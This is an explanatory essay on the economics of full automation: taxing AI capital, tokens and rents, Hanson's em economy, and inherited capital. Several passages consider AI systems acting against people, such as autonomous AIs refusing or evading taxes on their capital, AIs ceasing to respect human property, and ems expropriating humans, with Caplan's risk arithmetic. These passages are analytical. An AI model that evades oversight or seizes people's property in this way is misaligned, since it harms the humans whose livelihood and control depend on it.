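If capital starts at 100 units and doubles every year before tax, people would receive 8 units in the first year under a 4 percent tax and 61 under a 31 percent tax. But after the tax, capital would grow by 92 percent a year at the lower rate and by only 39 percent at the higher one. From the eighth year on, people would receive more under the lower tax, and after 20 years they would receive almost 90 times as much. Even under the higher tax, though, they would by then consume about 680 times as much as they did at first. If additional consumption loses value as quickly as a σ of 0.5 implies, people that rich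 would gain little from more, so the higher tax's extra income in the early years would matter more, because people who had just lost their wages would need it most.

In the simple version, the best tax depends on human patience, as Korinek and Lockwood stress. Patience matters much less when growth is fast and σ is 0.5. With capital doubling yearly, lowering β from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the best rate only from 30 to 33 percent. The formula can also give a negative rate if people are very willing to wait, as it does with σ at 2 and G at 1.2. Their rule then sets the tax to zero, and people in the model would never consume anything, since tax revenue is their only income.

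The same elasticity matters in an older dispute about taxing capital that people own. Economists long relied on Kenneth Judd's 1985 result that the best long-run tax on capital is zero. Straub and Werning, in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* (2020), prove that in Judd's main model the best long-run tax is positive whenever the elasticity is below 1. At higher elasticities it falls to zero, but perhaps only after centuries of high taxes. Sanchirico, in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High* (2020), adds that Judd's result depends on an unstated assumption about how saving responds to tax. Korinek and Lockwood's argument against taxing ordinary returns in stage 1 is similar to Judd's, but it also assumes that the government can tax spending instead, and the case for not taxing capital is weak where it can't.

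### Why would the AI pay?

The model assumes that the government can collect the tax. The AI does not hide its capital, resist the tax collectors or move to a country with lower taxes. Matthew Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, questioned this assumption in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), a comment on an earlier draft. Weinzierl expects taxing capital to be easy if people still control the AIs. Most countries already tax dividends and company profits, and taxing the biggest winners helps people accept the economic system as legitimate. But if people do not control the AIs, Weinzierl asks why an AI would "allow" the tax at all, and doubts that taxation would mean much. Korinek and Lockwood thank Weinzierl in the final paper but still do not explain what would make the AI pay.

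The AI would have a strong motive to refuse to pay. With an annual tax of 4 percent on its capital, after 20 years it would own only 44 percent of what it would have owned without the tax. With a 31 percent tax, it would own about 1/1,500. Both rates are the best ones for people, in a model that gives no weight to the AI's losses. A fixed pension like Moravec's would cost the AI much less.

The model also assumes that the AI spends the same fraction of its resources whatever the tax rate. The government taxes only what the AI has not yet spent, so the AI could pay less tax by spending sooner. In the model it doesn't, because its own elasticity is 1. If its elasticity were 2, the fraction it left unspent would be proportional to 1 − τ, so a 31 percent tax would shrink the tax base by 31 percent in the first year.

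Tax inspectors would also need to distinguish the AI's consumption from its investment. The AI might build a larger data centre to earn more later, or because it wants one for its own sake. Existing company taxes would not help much, since firms can deduct interest and the wear on their equipment, which roughly exempts the normal return on capital. In *The future of tax policy*, a version for general readers, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) say that a tax on autonomous AIs would have to cover all the resources they accumulate, not just the profits in their accounts.

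These problems would disappear if a public or non-profit AI worked for people, because it would spend nothing on goals of its own. In the simple version of the model, it should give people 4 percent of its resources each year and reinvest the rest.

### Taxing rents more heavily than normal returns

The best tax also depends on whether the AI earns only normal returns. Suppose investors need a 5 percent return before they will build a data centre. If the data centre would earn exactly 5 percent, even a small tax on that return could stop them from building. If it would earn 20 percent because it has no competitors, the extra 15 points are rent. A government could take 90 percent of the rent and leave investors with 6.5 percent, so they would still build. Korinek and Lockwood therefore think governments could tax rents at close to 100 percent.

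Governments would first have to separate rent from the normal return. A cash-flow tax does this in theory by letting a company deduct its whole investment at once, but not its interest payments. Suppose the tax rate is 50 percent and a company invests $100. The deduction saves it $50 in tax, so it puts in only $50 of its own. If the project returns $105, the company keeps $52.50 after tax, which is a 5 percent return on its $50, the same as it would earn without the tax. The government has in effect paid half the cost in exchange for half the proceeds. This works only if the government also pays its half when a project fails, which is hard to arrange for companies with no profits to deduct from.

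High profits can also be a reward for risk. Suppose ten companies each invest $1 billion, nine lose everything, and the tenth ends up with $11 billion. As a group, they have earned 10 percent. If the government treated the winner's $10 billion profit as rent and taxed it at 90 percent, the group would have only $2 billion left after investing $10 billion, so companies that expected such a tax would not have invested.

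Some rents are easier to identify because nobody can make more of the asset that earns them. Land is the classic case, and Korinek and Lockwood add radio frequencies, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and datasets that nobody can copy. Taxing these rents can still do harm, since companies would stop searching for new deposits if the government took all the proceeds.

In the harvesting model, the best tax is low because people consume the revenue, and capital that people consume cannot grow. Taxing rents slows growth for the same reason, even if it does not discourage the AI. A government could safely take all of the AI's rents only if it reinvested much of the money, for example through a public fund.

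### Taxes on tokens, chips and robots

Most proposed AI taxes fall on either consumption or capital, so Korinek and Lockwood assign each tax to one of their stages. AI companies often charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word that an AI model reads or writes.

| Tax | What it falls on | Main stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold to consumers | Human consumption | 1 |
| Robot services, such as home cleaning | Human consumption | 1 |
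| Digital services sold to consumers | Human consumption | 1 |
| Computing hardware | Capital | 2 |
| Ownership of robots | Capital | 2 |

In stage 1, Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens bought by someone chatting with an AI at home, but not those a factory uses to plan production, because taxing the factory's tokens would add to costs at every step between the factory and the shop. They compare a tax on computing hardware now to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. AI companies would welcome that conclusion, and Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's economic advisory council, though Anthropic had no input into the analysis. In stage 2, the advice reverses, because the AIs then accumulate hardware and robots.

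Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a way to collect a token tax in stage 1. A company that charged a consumer $1 for tokens would owe, say, 10 cents to the government of the country where the consumer lives, so countries without their own AI companies would also get revenue. Small AI companies would be exempt.

An AI company could evade a token tax by underreporting the tokens it sold, or by hiding the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check the counts from outside. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet do the first two reliably, so a token tax would now need inspections of the models themselves, the most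 intrusive option. A company that ran a freely available model on its own computers would escape the cloud companies' checks, and catching it might require an international register of advanced chips.

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation. If engineers halved the computation needed to write a website, a tax on computation would raise half as much, while a fixed tax on each token would raise the same amount. But their own proposal taxes a percentage of the bill, so it would also raise less if competition led companies to pass the savings on to customers.

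*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a separate argument for taxing automation while people still have jobs. In its model, a firm that replaces workers with AI keeps everything it saves on wages, but the laid-off workers buy less from all firms, so its rivals bear most of the lost sales. In one example, AI does a task for 30 percent of the wage, and each replaced worker reduces the industry's sales by 35 percent of the wage. With many competitors, firms then automate twice as much as would be best for their combined profits. A tax on each automated task equal to the sales other firms lose, here about 35 percent of the wage, would correct this. A tax on profits would not, because it reduces the gain and the loss from automating a task in the same proportion. The argument depends on workers' spending, so it no longer applies once wages have disappeared.

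### Taxing software or hardware

In their September 2026 survey of redistributive policies, Growiec and colleagues also ask whether governments should tax AI software or the machines that run it. They find that a token tax could at first reduce inequality even more than a tax on capital, because so few people own AI companies. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies, and ownership of AI software is probably even more concentrated.

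The advantage fades as income shifts from software to the chips and robots that run it. In a simple version of their formula, which weights hardware and software equally and makes them depend moderately strongly on each other, software's share of all income is K ÷ (K + S), where K is hardware and S is the work that software can do. That share is 10 percent if S is 9 times K, and 1 percent if S is 99 times K. A tax on hardware or on capital generally would keep its revenue. But software's share approaches zero only if software keeps outgrowing hardware. Elsewhere in the paper, Growiec and colleagues assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, which would hold software's share steady.

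They also consider selling permits to build chips and robots, an idea from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*. Countries would cap total production, sell permits to the highest bidders and pay the revenue to citizens. This is like a tax on hardware but harder to evade, because companies pay before they build. A tax on electricity would also be easy to collect, since meters already measure its use. But natural resources as a whole earn less than 5 percent of income, so taxes on them might raise too little for some time.

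While people still work, the best policy may even be to subsidise AI. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), the same economists assume that AI raises the pay of manual workers relative to office workers. Taxing high earners risks making them work less and settle for a lower income. AI reduces that temptation by narrowing the pay gap, so the best policy in their model taxes traditional capital and subsidises AI. In the September survey, they say that taxing AI may become better once office workers are at a disadvantage.

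All these recommendations assume that people remain in control. Growiec and colleagues also describe an economy in which AIs own a growing share of the machines but still respect human property. People would keep what they had, but their share of the total would shrink towards zero. If the AIs stopped respecting human property, they would decide what people received, which could be nothing, and "our own humble redistribution policies will become irrelevant".

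## Living on capital in Robin Hanson's em economy

People who owned enough capital could live on it without taxing the AIs, as long as the AIs respected their property. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy in which this might happen. The workers are ems, software emulations of particular human brains. To make one, engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, model how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the model on a fast computer. They would not need to understand how the brain thinks. The em would have the memories and habits of the person scanned, and the engineers could copy it a million times.

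Copying on that scale would make wages collapse. Hanson expects that once about 1,000 people have ems competing for jobs, almost all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware, a level few people could live on.

Output would double every month, growing about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson says in Fox Business' *Rule Breaker Investing* (2016) that this would seem slow to a typical em, which would think 1,000 times as fast as a human and experience a month as most of a century. He expects the era to last only a year or two and does not know what would follow. If energy use grew as fast as output, it would pass the limit set by Earth's sunlight in little more than a year.

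Hanson presents the scenario as one possibility among many. In 2016 he thought ordinary AI would need two to four more centuries to match people at everything, and he said faster progress would be a sign that ems might not come first. Ordinary AI has since advanced far faster than that, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), Hanson says that all humans would have to retire, but that as a group they would be rich. Before the first em existed, people would own everything, including the land, companies and patents that the em economy would grow from. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson predicts that the wealth of people who own property or machine businesses would grow about as fast as the economy. Even a small part of that wealth would be enough to live on comfortably.

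### Why ems might leave human property alone

Hanson's main argument in the book is that ems might spare humans for the same reasons that workers today could rob pensioners but don't. Workers hold back partly because robbing pensioners would endanger the legal and financial systems that workers rely on too, and partly because they have retired relatives and friends. Bryan Caplan, an economist who works with Hanson at George Mason University, quotes the passage in *Hanson's Predictions*.

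Workers today also have a reason to protect retirees because they expect to grow old themselves, but no em expects to become human. Hanson answers that ems retire too. Their minds become inflexible after perhaps a century of subjective experience, and they then run at a slow speed that costs very little. An em that wants to keep its savings has a reason to defend the laws that protect savings.

But ems could write a law that protected retired ems and excluded humans. Governments have confiscated the property of particular minorities while their courts still enforced everyone else's contracts. Hanson recommends mixing em and human institutions, which would make this harder. For instance, if ems and humans held shares in the same funds, ems could take the humans' shares only by making an exception to the rules that protected their own.

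*Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson's response to the philosopher David Chalmers, applies the legal argument to superintelligent machines in general. Older generations would save for retirement and pay younger ones to keep certain loyalties. If courts enforced these contracts consistently, later generations might hesitate to break them for fear of undermining other contracts. Chalmers would ideally like to prove that AIs will always have benign values and will pass them on to any AIs they build. Hanson thinks contracts are much easier to achieve than such a proof, though he accepts that they might fail.

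The argument from social ties depends more on ems being human-like. An em would remember a human life and might have human siblings. Hanson points out that wars happen between separate nations and ethnic groups, but never between tall and short people, who trade with and marry each other. Ems and humans would find it hard to stay close, though, because a one-minute wait for a person's answer would feel like almost 17 hours to an em running at 1,000 times human speed. Most ems would also live in a few dense cities, away from people. An AI not copied from a human brain would have no such family ties, so only the legal argument would apply to it.

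### How much a person would need to own

Suppose a person has wealth W, earns a rate of return r, and spends C at the end of each year. After a year they have W + rW − C. Their wealth never shrinks if the return, rW, is at least as large as C, so they can keep spending C for ever if

W ≥ C ÷ r.

A person who needs the money at the start of each year must have one extra year's spending in hand.

| Yearly return | Wealth needed to spend $30,000 at the end of each year | Wealth needed to spend it at the start |
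|---|---|---|
| 5% | $600,000 | $630,000 |
| 18% | $167,000 | $197,000 |
| 30% | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| 100% | $30,000 | $60,000 |

If wealth doubled every month, as in Hanson's scenario, someone with $5,000 could spend $2,500 at the start of every month forever, because the remaining $2,500 would grow back to $5,000 before the next month began. These figures are after tax and inflation.

The formula uses the return on the person's own assets, which may be far below the return in the wider economy. Hanson expects interest rates to soar, but higher rates would help only people making new loans. Someone with $30,000 in old bonds at 5 percent would still get $1,500 a year. A reader commenting on *Chalmers Reply #2* says that hyperinflation could wipe out old wealth, although this would hurt owners of cash and bonds much more than owners of land or shares. Hanson advises people to diversify,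 since nobody knows which assets will do well.

People also need enough capital to live on until the high returns arrive. Suppose someone with $100,000 loses their job and spends $30,000 at the end of each year, while their assets still earn 5 percent. After three years they have about $21,000. If returns then jump to 100 percent, they have about $12,000 after the fourth year and run out at the end of the fifth, even though they started with more than three times the $30,000 they would have needed at the new rate. If returns had jumped a year earlier, they would have had $48,750 left and could have lived on it forever. A three-year delay is realistic by Hanson's own estimate. In the 2008 article, he calculates that if growth accelerated as gradually as it did in the Industrial Revolution, yearly doubling would begin within three years of the first clear signs.

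Most people own little besides their ability to work, so Hanson recommends that everyone have "assets or insurance". If the chance of ems taking most jobs were 1 percent a year, a fair price for a policy paying $30,000 would be about $300 a year. The $30,000 would support someone permanently only if it could then earn 100 percent a year. The insurer would have to hold assets that kept their value through the transition, or it would go bankrupt when everyone claimed.

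Hanson says that people with no assets, charity or state support would probably starve. But he thinks governments could tax rich humans to support poor ones with less harm than such taxes do now, because retired people can't respond by working less. A heavy tax could still discourage saving. Caplan asks why humans wouldn't tax the ems too. But if most ems earned barely enough to keep running, a tax on their wages would raise little and would mainly reduce the number of ems that could support themselves.

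### Growing richer while owning a smaller share

In Hanson's earlier growth model, human income could soar if people kept a constant fraction of all capital. *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009) quotes him as saying that people might also collect part of the machines' wages, through ownership or debt. *The Age of Em* predicts that humans' share of capital will fall because they would invest less skilfully and attentively than ems and spend more of their income. Hanson still expects total human wealth to rise fast.

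An owner's wealth can grow even as their share of all wealth shrinks. If an owner spends 10 percent of their wealth each year, after collecting the return, while everyone else earns the same return and reinvests everything, the owner's share falls by about a tenth every year. After 50 years it is about 0.5 percent (0.9^50) of its original size. With a return of 30 percent a year, an owner who began with $1 million would by then have about $2.6 billion, while someone who began with the same amount and spent nothing would have about $500 billion.

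At a return of 5 percent, the same habit would leave the owner with only $59,000. In general, if r is the annual return and s is the fraction of their wealth the owner spends each year, their wealth grows only when (1 + r)(1 − s) is greater than 1. Someone spending 10 percent therefore needs a return of more than about 11 percent.

Humans' share of wealth falls more slowly when they own most of it, because their spending then slows the growth of total wealth. If humans started with 90 percent of all wealth and ems with 10 percent, humans would still own about 4 percent after 50 years.

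In Hanson's scenario, poor investing would probably reduce people's share of wealth more than spending would. Someone who spent 10 percent of their wealth each year would keep about 81 percent of their original share after two years, by which time the em era might be over. Someone whose investments doubled every five weeks while the economy doubled every four would keep only about 3 percent of their original share over the same period, though they would still be nearly two million times richer than when they started. Such a lag seems likely for someone who checks their investments once a day, because a typical em experiences almost three years between those checks.

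Even so, a tiny share of all wealth may not buy much influence over the law that protects the owner's property.

Caplan denies that humans' share would fall. He argues that ems would be property, so humans would own everything no matter how badly they invested. He expects companies to copy humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. Hanson replies in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the most productive people he knows are nothing like that, and he asks for research showing otherwise. In 2008, though, Hanson had allowed for something close to Caplan's view, writing that if docile minds proved the most productive, the economy might run on trillions of copies of a few of them. He also thinks slavery would add little to owners' profits, because free ems would work for barely more than their running costs. Whether ems are free would therefore matter more for who controls the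 economy than for how much people earn from it.

### A small risk, many times a year

Caplan argues on Econlib (2016) that in the world *The Age of Em* describes, ems would likely expropriate humans, meaning take their property without consent or fair payment. Because ems think so fast, many generations of them would pass in one human year. If each generation had even a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, Caplan writes, the chance in a single human year would be around 40 percent.

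The arithmetic is right if about 100 generations pass in a year. Each generation has a 99.5 percent chance of leaving humans alone, and 0.995^100 is about 0.61, so the risk is 39 percent. After two years it would be 63 percent.

But 100 generations a year is a high number. An em running at 1,000 times human speed experiences 1,000 years in one human year, so each generation would last only ten subjective years. If generations lasted 25 years, as among humans, there would be 40 in a year, and the risk would be 18 percent. If a generation lasted as long as an em's career, which Hanson puts at up to a century, there would be ten in a year, and the risk would be 5 percent. Even at that rate, the risk over 50 human years would be 92 percent, which is too high for anyone who hopes to live on their capital for decades.

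Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em* that Caplan misread him as promising more than he can. He says that calling it "a reasonable hope" that humans would become the retirees of the em economy is very different from telling people not to worry. He adds that he can say little about what happens after the first year or two. In a rejoinder on Econlib, Caplan asks whether the argument is wrong and, if so, why. Hanson's later reply lists three substantive objections from Caplan's first review, which do not include expropriation.

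Hanson could have questioned the assumption that every generation faces the same risk, regardless of what earlier generations did. Caplan offers no evidence for the 0.5 percent figure, which is only an illustration. Even if it is right for the first generation, the risk over a whole year depends heavily on what happens in the other 99 generations that the table assumes.

| How the risk behaves | First generation | Whole year |
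|---|---|---|
| Every generation has the same independent risk | 0.5% | 39% |
| There is a 5% chance that ems are hostile, in which case each generation has a 10% risk; otherwise there is none | 0.5% | 5% |
| The risk halves with each generation | 0.5% | 1% |
| The risk rises steadily to 1.5% by the last generation | 0.5% | 63% |

In the second row, the danger depends mostly on what the first ems are like. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred people, so if those people respect property, later copies may well respect it too. Each peaceful generation is then evidence that the next will also be peaceful. The third row fits Hanson's view that contracts become harder to break as more people and ems rely on them.

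Caplan expects the risk of expropriation to rise. In a shorter assessment on Econlib, he argues that within a few generations ems would develop their own identity and social networks, while humans would contribute nothing and still own most of the wealth. The danger seems serious. Hanson himself says that ems would go through thousands of years of cultural change while humans lived through only a year or two, and laws and friendships from the start of the era might not survive it. Humans could also lose everything to a single generation of ems, even if all the others behaved well.

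Caplan does not expect this, because he thinks real ems would be docile. He argues that Hanson can't both assume ems are human enough to have friends, religions and politics and trust them to leave a rich, idle minority alone for thousands of subjective years.

### Would the economy really double every month?

Caplan calls monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". Hanson bases it partly on how fast factories can reproduce their own equipment. Some 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days. Such a printer could copy itself in a week if other machines could make the remaining parts as quickly, or in about five weeks if those parts took ten times as long.

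Hanson's other argument comes from history. Output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution, or 60 times as fast. The change from hunting to farming had sped up growth about 250 times. In the 2008 article, Hanson says that a similar jump would make output double between every week and every month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 instead gives a range of about three weeks to three months. One month is within that range, but two earlier jumps are very little evidence for a third.

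Caplan objects that an economy doubling every month would meet "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". He says zoning rules alone could prevent such growth, and that natural resources and suitable locations would run short as well. He puts the chance that ems would cause such growth at one in a million at most. Hanson answers that people eventually overcame similar obstacles to farming and industry. He thinks the first city or country to remove the obstacles might quickly dominate the world, which would be a strong reason to try.

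Caplan also says the economy will never double even once a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, commented on the post to ask which part of the infrastructure no amount of technology could double in that time. Caplan's obstacles are a better argument against monthly doubling than yearly doubling, because a year leaves far more time to get permission for mines and power stations and to build them.

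Slower growth would not make human property any safer, because the number of em generations in a year depends on how fast ems think, and Hanson says their speed would add little to economic growth. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate, which is now about 3 percent. If he is right about both growth and expropriation, people would face the same danger and need far more capital to live on. At a return of 6 percent, a person would need $500,000, far more than most people own, to spend $30,000 a year.

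## Who would own the machines: Trammell and Patel on inherited capital

Most people today don't own enough to live on the returns, and fast growth might not help them catch up with those who do. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that once machines can do all work, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at that point, or to their heirs.

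The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because rich people save more and earn higher returns. He thought only shocks such as large wars or spendthrift heirs interrupted this process. Trammell and Patel think his account will probably hold in the future, though they believe it was wrong about the past.

### Why saving by the rich used to raise wages

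A tool is worth little without a worker to use it, so if rich people build more machines while the number of workers stays the same, each machine earns less and each worker earns more. Trammell and Patel compare the owners of capital to people who own all the oases in a desert. An owner who digs another oasis gets richer, but if they all keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls.

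The strength of this effect depends on how easily machines can replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, here called e. (Korinek and Lockwood's elasticity, which concerns saving, is a different quantity.) If e is constant, each doubling of capital per worker multiplies the ratio of capital income to labour income by

2^(1 − 1/e).

This factor is below 1 when e is below 1 and above 1 when e is above 1. The table shows the effect of doubling capital per worker in an economy where capital initially receives 40 percent of income.

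| | Machines replace workers poorly (e = 0.5) | Machines replace workers well (e = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Return on each unit of capital | falls 61% | falls 18% |
| Total income from capital | falls 22% | rises 65% |
| Wages | rise 56% | rise 17% |
| Capital share afterwards | 25% | 49% |

With e at 0.5, the rich as a group lose by saving more, and workers gain. With e at 2, capital's share keeps rising, and after ten doublings it would be about 96 percent. Wages would by then be 13 times their starting level, so workers need not be poor even if labour's share is tiny. Trammell and Patel accept this and say wages might even be very high after full automation. Wages collapse only if machines become nearly perfect replacements for people and cheap enough to undercut them.

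The evidence that e has been below 1 is strong. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They also argue that if machines could already multiply without more workers, better technology would have made growth accelerate. Instead, the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries. Piketty's main evidence that e was above 1 is that capital's share of income dipped in Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was scarce. Heavy regulation of capital in those years could explain the dip.

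Economists agree less about the future. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, supports the essay's premise. In the model in Restrepo (2025), labour's share of output approaches zero as computing power grows, even if people keep some kinds of work to themselves. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, thinks people may keep paying for human company and attention. In a June 2026 discussion on Patel's podcast, Imas described an experiment in which, when only one copy existed, people offered much more for an art print by a human than for one by an AI. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot. Trammell expects people to spend most of their growing wealth on new machine-made goods, as they have since the Middle Ages, but says either outcome is possible.

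### Who owns capital now

If nearly all income came from capital, income would become at least as unequal as wealth is now. America's Gini coefficient is 0.75 for wealth and 0.42 for income before redistribution. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The coefficient is half the average gap between two randomly chosen people, divided by the average amount, so a Gini of 0.75 means that the average gap in wealth between two random Americans is one and a half times the average wealth.

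About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Trammell and Patel note that many of them have borrowed against future wages and could not repay their debts if wages disappeared.

Shares matter more than other wealth because they are claims on the companies that would own the machines. The essay gives these figures for American households in 2023:

| Households, by wealth | Share of all publicly traded stock | Holding compared with the average |
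|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 times |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 times |
| Next 40% | 6% | about one seventh |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | one fiftieth |

Inequality between these four groups alone gives a Gini of 0.90, and inequality within each group pushes it higher. For the poorest half to receive an average of $30,000 a year from their shares, the average American adult would have to receive $1.5 million. That is about 14 times present output per adult, and all of it would have to be paid to shareholders. If output doubled every year, it would reach that level in four years, but many people in the poorest half would still receive nothing because they own no shares.

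In 2022 about 58 percent of American households owned shares directly or through funds, the highest proportion on record, according to Axios' *A record share of U.S. households now own stocks* (2023). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (2026) reports that by 2025 only 19 percent of families owned shares directly, though their typical holding had risen 83 percent to $30,000. That $30,000 would be enough to live on only if it returned about 100 percent a year.

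### Cheap houses and private companies

Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and most of it is the homes they live in. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is almost the worst asset to own during a leap in automation. Nobody can use it to make chips, robots or energy, and while the very rich might bid up the price of a beautiful beach, they won't do the same for ordinary family homes around Kansas City.

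Land could eventually become valuable if solar panels and robot factories cover it, but a cheap house comes with very little land. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana at about $920 an acre. Most of a house's price pays for the building, which slowly wears out, or for being near other people, which would matter less if nobody commuted. The owner could still live there without paying rent, which is worth a good deal to someone without wages, but could not sell the house for a meaningful stake in the AI economy.

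Small savers also have trouble buying the assets that would gain most. Much of the economy's growth comes from young companies that expand very quickly. Founders, early employees and large investors own most of the shares while these companies are private. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent in 2025. They attribute the rise to the growing importance of secret technology. Big investors can pay experts to examine the technology, but small investors can't tell what it is worth, so they offer less for the shares.

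Trammell and Patel expect this to get worse as wealth becomes more concentrated. Companies sell shares to the public to reach more investors, but if a few people owned nearly all the money, everyone else would have little to invest.

Since Trammell and Patel wrote their essay, two of the best-known private companies have gone public. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June 2026 and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares in the offering for small investors. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) adds that index funds and workplace pension plans could give many more Americans a stake over time.

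So the claim that ordinary savers can't invest in AI companies is weaker than it was in 2025. On Patel's podcast, Trammell said that, excluding tiny firms, private companies make up well under 20 percent of the total value of American firms, and guessed that buying a share of the whole economy would keep getting easier. But small investors can usually buy only after the fastest growth is over. Anthropic's 20 percent is about $16 billion, or roughly $120 for each American household, and buyers paid a price that already reflected the company's success.

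### Small differences that compound

If everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and suffered no shocks, inequality would be extreme but would stop growing. Trammell and Patel suggest an income Gini of 0.95 as an example. Inequality would rise further if some people persistently saved more or earned more than others, because saving by the rich would no longer raise everyone else's wages.

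Fast growth makes such differences matter far more. Suppose two people start with equal wealth, and one reinvests 90 percent of their return each year while the other reinvests half. If both earn 5 percent a year, the thriftier one is about 1.5 times as rich as the other after 20 years. If both earn 100 percent, the thriftier one is about 113 times as rich, though the other is still more than 3,000 times richer than at the start.

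Shocks might also become rarer. Family fortunes usually end when an heir spends them, but trusts already let people leave money that their descendants can't spend quickly, and AI managers might follow such instructions more reliably than human ones. People who live much longer could also keep control of their own fortunes. Charitable foundations could grow without limit too. American law requires them to spend at least 5 percent of their assets a year, which would hardly slow their growth if they earned 50 percent.

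Young people could no longer build wealth in the usual way, by saving part of their wages. American families headed by someone aged 75 or over are now the wealthiest age group, and the youngest families became poorer between 2022 and 2025, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026). Without wages, a person's wealth would depend almost entirely on how much their parents owned and when they passed it on, and anyone who spent their inheritance could not earn it back.

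Poor countries would face much the same problem. For about 75 years they have grown faster than rich ones on average, because they have many workers who become much more productive with imported machines and methods. If machines needed no workers, investors would have no particular reason to build there. Trammell and Patel conclude that, to a first approximation, the ratio of incomes between countries would stay fixed at the ratio of their capital per person. Oil or minerals could help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

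On Patel's podcast, Trammell advised poor countries to start investing in the global economy now, through a state fund or by subsidising their citizens' share purchases. What they should buy depends on who profits from AI. If AI becomes a cheap input like electricity, most companies will gain from it and a broad fund will do well. If a few AI companies keep the profits, as social media platforms did, a country that doesn't own shares in them will miss most of the gain.

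### Taxing capital that can move

Trammell and Patel recommend a global tax on capital, with higher rates for richer people. They accept that it would slow growth because they want to spread ownership, and the power that comes with it, as well as income. If the aim were only to share income, they say, the state might as well own everything and pay everyone equally.

Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily and top up small ones, perhaps starting with a grant at birth. About half of what people leave behind is money they kept in case they lived longer, so taxing it should reduce saving less than a tax on the living would. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that AI would probably cure ageing, leaving few inheritances to tax.

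A tax on land and other natural resources would not slow growth, and owners can't move land abroad. But nobody would own an acre that earned less than its tax, so the revenue can't exceed what resources earn, about 5 percent of income. That would be enough for a basic pension in a fast-growing economy. If AI output started at $10 trillion a year and doubled yearly, 5 percent of it could pay everyone in the world $30,000 a year from year 9. The tax would do little to reduce inequality, because the owners of machines would keep the other 95 percent.

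The state could also require rich people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, which would stop the fortunes of the thriftiest from outgrowing everyone else's. Trammell and Patel admit that people might count investments, such as research, as spending. Mowshowitz thinks the rule would cause enormous waste, since the easiest way for someone with far too much money to comply would be to destroy things. The state might also need to limit how fast poor people could spend, so that nobody used up the only capital they would ever have.

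A tax on capital in one country would drive investment to others, and fast growth would speed this up. Suppose an investor has $1 million in each of two countries, and one raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but reinvests all returns in the other country. At a 5 percent return, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. At 100 percent, it would have three times as much after one year. Capital also moves faster when equipment wears out quickly, and Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 percent of their value each year.

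Companies now hesitate to move because they need skilled workers, but robot factories could operate almost anywhere. That includes space, where Moravec also expected them to go. Each country would then gain by taxing capital slightly less than its neighbours, even though all of them would raise more money if none undercut the others, so Trammell and Patel call for an international agreement.

Large countries can sometimes force small ones to cooperate. In 2010, the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. This worked because Switzerland's small population kept its economy small. In an AI economy, a tax haven could outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. If a haven started with 1 percent of the world's capital and doubled it every year, while taxes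 held growth elsewhere to 60 percent a year, the haven would own more than the rest of the world after 21 years.

Mowshowitz is less worried about tax competition on Earth. Governments can forbid capital from leaving, and if the major powers agreed on a tax, they could impose it on everyone else. He doubts that voters would still control those powers once governments no longer needed people as workers or soldiers.

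### Whether workers would pay the tax

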